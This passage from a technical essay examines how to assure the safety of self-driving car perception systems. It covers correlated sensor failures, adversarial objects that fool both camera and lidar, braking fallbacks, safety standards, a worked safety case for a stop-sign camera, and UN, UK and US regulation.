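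Channels can also fail together without sharing any part. For example, if all failures happen in fog, one hour in 100 is foggy, and each channel then fails with probability 1%, each channel's failure probability over all hours is still 10⁻⁴. Even if the channels fail independently within the fog, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, again 10⁻⁶.

Knight and Leveson (1986) found the same effect among programmers. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard, and separate teams tend to get the same ones wrong. The four pornography detectors in *Stealthy Porn* also missed many of the same images.

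### Mobileye's case for testing the channels separately

Mobileye has made the best-known argument for redundant sensing. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed three subsystems, with the car following the majority. If each one makes a dangerous mistake with probability p, the chance of a wrong majority is at most:

3 × c × p²

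Here c is an upper bound on how many times more often two subsystems fail together than if they were independent. With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, the result is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below their target of 10⁻⁹. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer could then test each subsystem for about 300,000 hours instead of testing the whole system for three billion. Mobileye later based a product design on two channels, one using only cameras and the other radar and lidar.

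The value of c is the weak point in this calculation. In the example with 1% shared failures, c was about 100, because the two channels failed together at 10⁻⁶ rather than the 10⁻⁸ expected if their failures were independent. The same value would raise the three-subsystem result to 3 × 10⁻⁸, thirty times the target.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that bad weather affects both cameras and lidar, but differently. A camera may miss an object in the rain, while lidar may report one that isn't there because its pulses reflect off drops. If engineers count misses and false detections separately, it is more plausible that the two sensors fail independently. This is a good argument for ordinary obstacles in ordinary weather, but it is engineering reasoning and doesn't provide a measured value of c.

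Measuring c removes most of the saving. A manufacturer could record both channels on the same drives and check, for each camera failure, whether the other channel also failed. To show that fewer than 1% of failures are shared, the manufacturer needs 300 camera failures with none shared, which takes about three million hours if the camera fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. Showing directly that both channels fail together less than once in a million hours would take just as long. Showing that fewer than 0.01% are shared takes 300 million hours, the same as directly testing for a joint failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Extra driving in fog would produce failures faster, but only those caused by fog.

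Testing the channels separately can therefore show how reliable each one is. It can't by itself show that the pair reaches 10⁻⁸, because the improvement from 10⁻⁴ comes from assuming that the channels fail independently, which the test driving didn't establish. The argument also gives little assurance about the stop-sign camera, since radar and lidar can't provide a second reading of the sign.

### One object that deceives two sensors

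An attacker deliberately looks for one thing that will deceive both the camera and the lidar. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues slightly changed the shape of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone. They calculated which laser points and pixels the new shape would produce, then used gradients to find a shape that lowered detection confidence for both sensors. One printed object can do this because its surface affects both the laser pulses and the camera image.

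The attack hid objects more than 90% of the time across several object types and fusion methods. It also worked when the team 3D-printed an object and recorded it with a real lidar and camera. In a simulator, a car running industry-grade driving software hit the object every time. The result is closer to a laboratory attack than a product test, because the researchers knew the models they were attacking and did not test a car on the road. But it shows that a second type of sensor is not a guarantee, since nearly all failures on that object are shared by both sensors.

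How a car combines its sensors also matters. Tu and colleagues (2021) put a textured object on the roofs of vehicles to hide the vehicles from detectors that merge camera and lidar data inside one network. The attacks succeeded mostly through the image data. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri likewise warn in their survey, *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, that sensor fusion can amplify a perception error and pass it on to planning and control. This favours Mobileye's design over a merged network, because a car with separate channels can at least detect that they disagree.

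### When the fallback is braking

A runtime monitor checks the vision system while the car is driving and triggers a fallback when it detects a problem. It may check for dirt on the lens, images unlike those in training, or a disagreement between camera and map. Tesla's degradation detection system is one example. The simplest fallbacks are to warn the driver, slow down or stop.

Every monitor also raises false alarms, and these become dangerous when the fallback is braking. Suppose that the car brakes wherever the map has a stop sign, and that one sign in 1,000 on the map has since been removed. At six signs an hour, the car brakes without need 0.006 times an hour, or about once every 167 hours. If one of those stops in a million leads to a fatal rear-end crash, the fallback kills at a rate of:

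0.006 × 10⁻⁶ = 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

In the earlier example, missing one sign in 6,000 caused 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. Falling back on the map would prevent nearly all of those deaths, but its needless stops would cause more than half as many new ones. If one needless stop in 100,000 were fatal, the fallback would cause six times as many deaths as it prevented. In that case, only the attacks it stops could justify it, and nobody knows how many there are.

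Braking gently reduces this drawback. At 30 mph, a car that slows at 2 metres per second squared needs about 45 metres to stop, twice as far as at 4. A car that relies on its camera may not have that much room, but a car with the sign on its map can start braking well in advance. It could then slow to walking pace, check for crossing traffic and drive on, which would surprise the driver behind much less than a sudden stop.

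Attackers can also exploit the fallback itself, as the activists who put cones on robotaxis did. If a car stops whenever its camera and map disagree, an appearing attack becomes easier. Where the car stops also matters, because a stationary car in a fast lane is a hazard even if it stopped as designed.

In a driver-assistance car, the fallback is mostly the driver. Under the UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, the driver remains responsible and must stay involved to compensate for the traffic rules the system may not follow. The regulation also says that drivers supervise less as a system gets better. A sign reader that misses one sign in 6,000 could work for months without an error, so the driver may well not be watching when it makes one.

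An aircraft on approach can't stop, but it can climb away and try again. This go-around is a good fallback when a camera's estimate of the runway position disagrees with a satellite or radio signal, if the aircraft still has enough height and fuel. Designers also have to make sure that the monitor checking the camera's estimate doesn't depend on the same camera.

### What the standards ask for

No single standard covers all of this, and the ones that exist divide the problem by cause.

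UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Phil Koopman was its main author. It lists topics the safety case has to address and calls for an independent assessment, but it sets no failure rate and requires no particular sensor. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements chosen to show when a claim in the safety case has stopped being true. For a sign reader, a good indicator would be the number of times the camera and map disagree.

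ISO 21448 covers errors a system makes when nothing is broken. Under it, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a faded sign, that expose a weakness in the design. They sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so marks on a stop sign fall under it if they are ordinary graffiti but are left to security engineers if an attacker made them. A manufacturer with separate safety and security teams could find that neither has tested such marks.

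ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning in cars. It calls for a safety argument for the AI component, with evidence on the training data, the tests and the measures that protect the car in use. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a process called learning assurance for developing trained models, described in a concept paper (second issue, 2024). The developer defines the operational design domain, shows that the data cover it, trains the model, and tests it on data not used in training. The developer then converts the model for the aircraft's computer and verifies it again. EASA draws the process as a W because it goes down into detail and back up to verification twice. The second verification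 can find errors that the conversion introduced, including the rounding errors that may invalidate a proof.

EASA also asks developers to show how well a model generalises to new data and how stable it is under small changes to the input. The 2024 paper covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not yet advanced automation, such as a camera system that lands an aircraft without a pilot supervising it. In November 2025 EASA proposed turning its guidance into formal specifications.

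### A short safety case for the stop-sign camera

A safety case combines the different kinds of evidence and shows what each must prove. The example below is for a driver-assistance car that slows for stop signs on mapped town roads. The case must show that the sign reader and its safeguards cause fewer than 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, which is three tenths of the EU's figure for automated driving. All the numbers are assumed, and most come from earlier examples. The case does not rely on the driver to reduce the risk.

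| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The camera misses fewer than one ordinary sign in 6,000 | 18,000 independent signs read without a miss | A software update, or roads unlike those tested |
| 2. One ordinary missed sign in 100,000 kills someone | Crash records and simulation | More dangerous junctions than those studied |
| 3. Cars meet fewer than 1,500 attacks per million hours | Ten million hours without a recognised attack, plus staged attacks | A pattern that someone publishes next week |
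| 4. The best known pattern works less than a third of the time | Eight approaches on which it failed, plus a patch certificate for some signs | A better pattern |
| 5. The map supplies all but one in 1,000 of the signs under attack (weakest link) | A survey of 3,000 random signs, all of them on the map | An attacker who picks signs that the map lacks |
| 6. One successful attack in 100 kills someone | Analysis of the most dangerous junctions | Several cars fooled at one junction |
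| 7. One needless braking in a million kills someone | Track tests and rear-end crash records | Harder braking, or faster roads |

Claims 1 and 2 limit deaths from ordinary misses to 10⁻⁸ per hour, even without the map. Claims 3 to 6 give the limit for attacks:

0.0015 × 1/3 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

Needless braking adds 6 × 10⁻⁹. The total is 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, which is within the target.

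Claim 5 is the weakest part of the argument because it reduces the estimated harm a thousandfold on the evidence of a random survey. The survey shows how often the map lacks a randomly chosen sign, but attackers may deliberately choose signs that it lacks. If they chose only those, the map would give no protection, and deaths from attacks could reach 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, fifty times the EU's entire figure. The manufacturer should pay a team to look for unmapped signs as an attacker would. It could also switch the function off near roadworks, where most new signs are likely to be.

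Claim 3 is nearly as weak, because it depends on what other people do. The statistical claims are also less certain together than individually. If claims 1, 3, 4 and 5 each hold with 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all four hold is only 80%.

The patch certificate contributes less to the total than one might expect from its mathematics. It covers one small sticker on some signs, but the safety case must cover all signs and all practical attacks. For that broader claim, the case still relies on a test with the best pattern the team could find.

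### The new UN regulation

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum voted for two texts on automated driving with largely the same technical content. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model that countries such as the United States can write into their own law, while Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Regulation 185 can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because on 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

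The UN rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with a pass mark, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary of the draft, says that the manufacturer must show that its system is free from unreasonable risk. It says the draft sets no numerical performance limits but includes absolute statements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". An amendment proposed in June, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers describe how each feature responds to failures, including its fallback, its redundancy and the diversity of its systems. A reviewer of that description should ask whether a single cause could make several of these protections fail together.

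US carmakers support the international draft but object to some of its methods. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), their trade association, told NHTSA that the draft requires a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" but includes no way to measure this. It also pointed out that the draft doesn't specify whether the independent reviewer must come from outside the company, and asked that internal reviewers be allowed. It claimed that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft calls for.

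The Alliance would benefit from lighter review, so that last claim needs some caution. But if it is right, it weakens the whole approach, because a reviewer without the time or skill to question claim 5 above would see a total below the target and approve the car.

After release, manufacturers must monitor and report how their vehicles perform (UN News, 2026). They must also report "critical" and "significant" occurrences to the authorities and fit a system that records safety-related data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Judging by the Alliance's complaints that the draft's reporting thresholds are too broad, they include injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow. These thresholds may still miss some attacks, such as one where a car runs an altered stop sign without hitting anything.

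A May 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would have the vehicle's recorder save images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. At 30 mph a car travels about 94 metres in seven seconds, so the images would normally show its whole approach to a stop sign, including any stickers on it. Investigators would then have the frames they need to replay a suspected attack, but only if something triggers the recorder.

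Manufacturers and authorities may not be ready for this work. An EU-funded project described in Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) called the safety assessment of vehicles in use "conceptual, not yet operational". The UN's text will also change, since GlobalAutoRegs lists a second phase of work with at least two rounds of amendments.

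### Britain and the United States

Britain is still writing its safety rules for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, which the government will use to decide whether a self-driving vehicle may operate on public roads. The Department for Transport published a draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026) on 17 June, for a consultation that closed on 9 September. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the draft has ten principles, and their central aim is for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

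The same principles will apply after release. A summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) mentions a yearly evaluation of each fleet's performance and says the full framework is expected by late 2027. A yearly evaluation suits risks that change slowly but could miss a pattern that spreads within a week, so the manufacturer would need its own faster monitoring.

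The United States has no federal approval process for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and Sidley notes that none of these is equivalent to the UN text. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country taking part in the global agreement is expected to begin incorporating a new regulation unless it decides that it can't and gives the reason in writing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the current mix of state rules.

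The main federal duty after release is to report crashes. NHTSA has required this since 2021 for automated driving and for Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The current version of the order, which took effect on 16 June 2025, relaxed the rules for Level 2 cars. According to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, a crash in which the car has to be towed no longer needs to be reported unless someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. In 2026 NHTSA asked for permission to collect the reports for another three years.

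| Rules | Status | Duties after release | Do they cover a stop-sign camera in a car with a driver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | In force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest | Monitor performance, report listed occurrences, record data | No |
| EU automated-driving regulation | In force | Report data on vehicles in use to the approval authority | No |
| British safety principles | Draft | Yearly evaluation of the fleet | No |
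| US crash-reporting order | In force | Report listed crashes | Only as part of a Level 2 system |

The stop-sign camera falls outside most of these rules because it assists a driver. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* confirms that the UN framework leaves out assisted systems, and the EU and British rules in the table are also for self-driving vehicles. In the United States, a camera that only displays the sign isn't a Level 2 system, and even with a Level 2 car, the manufacturer doesn't have to report a missed stop sign that doesn't lead to a crash. A manufacturer could therefore comply with every rule in the table while its cars missed the same altered sign every day, unless it chose to count missed signs and look at the pictures.
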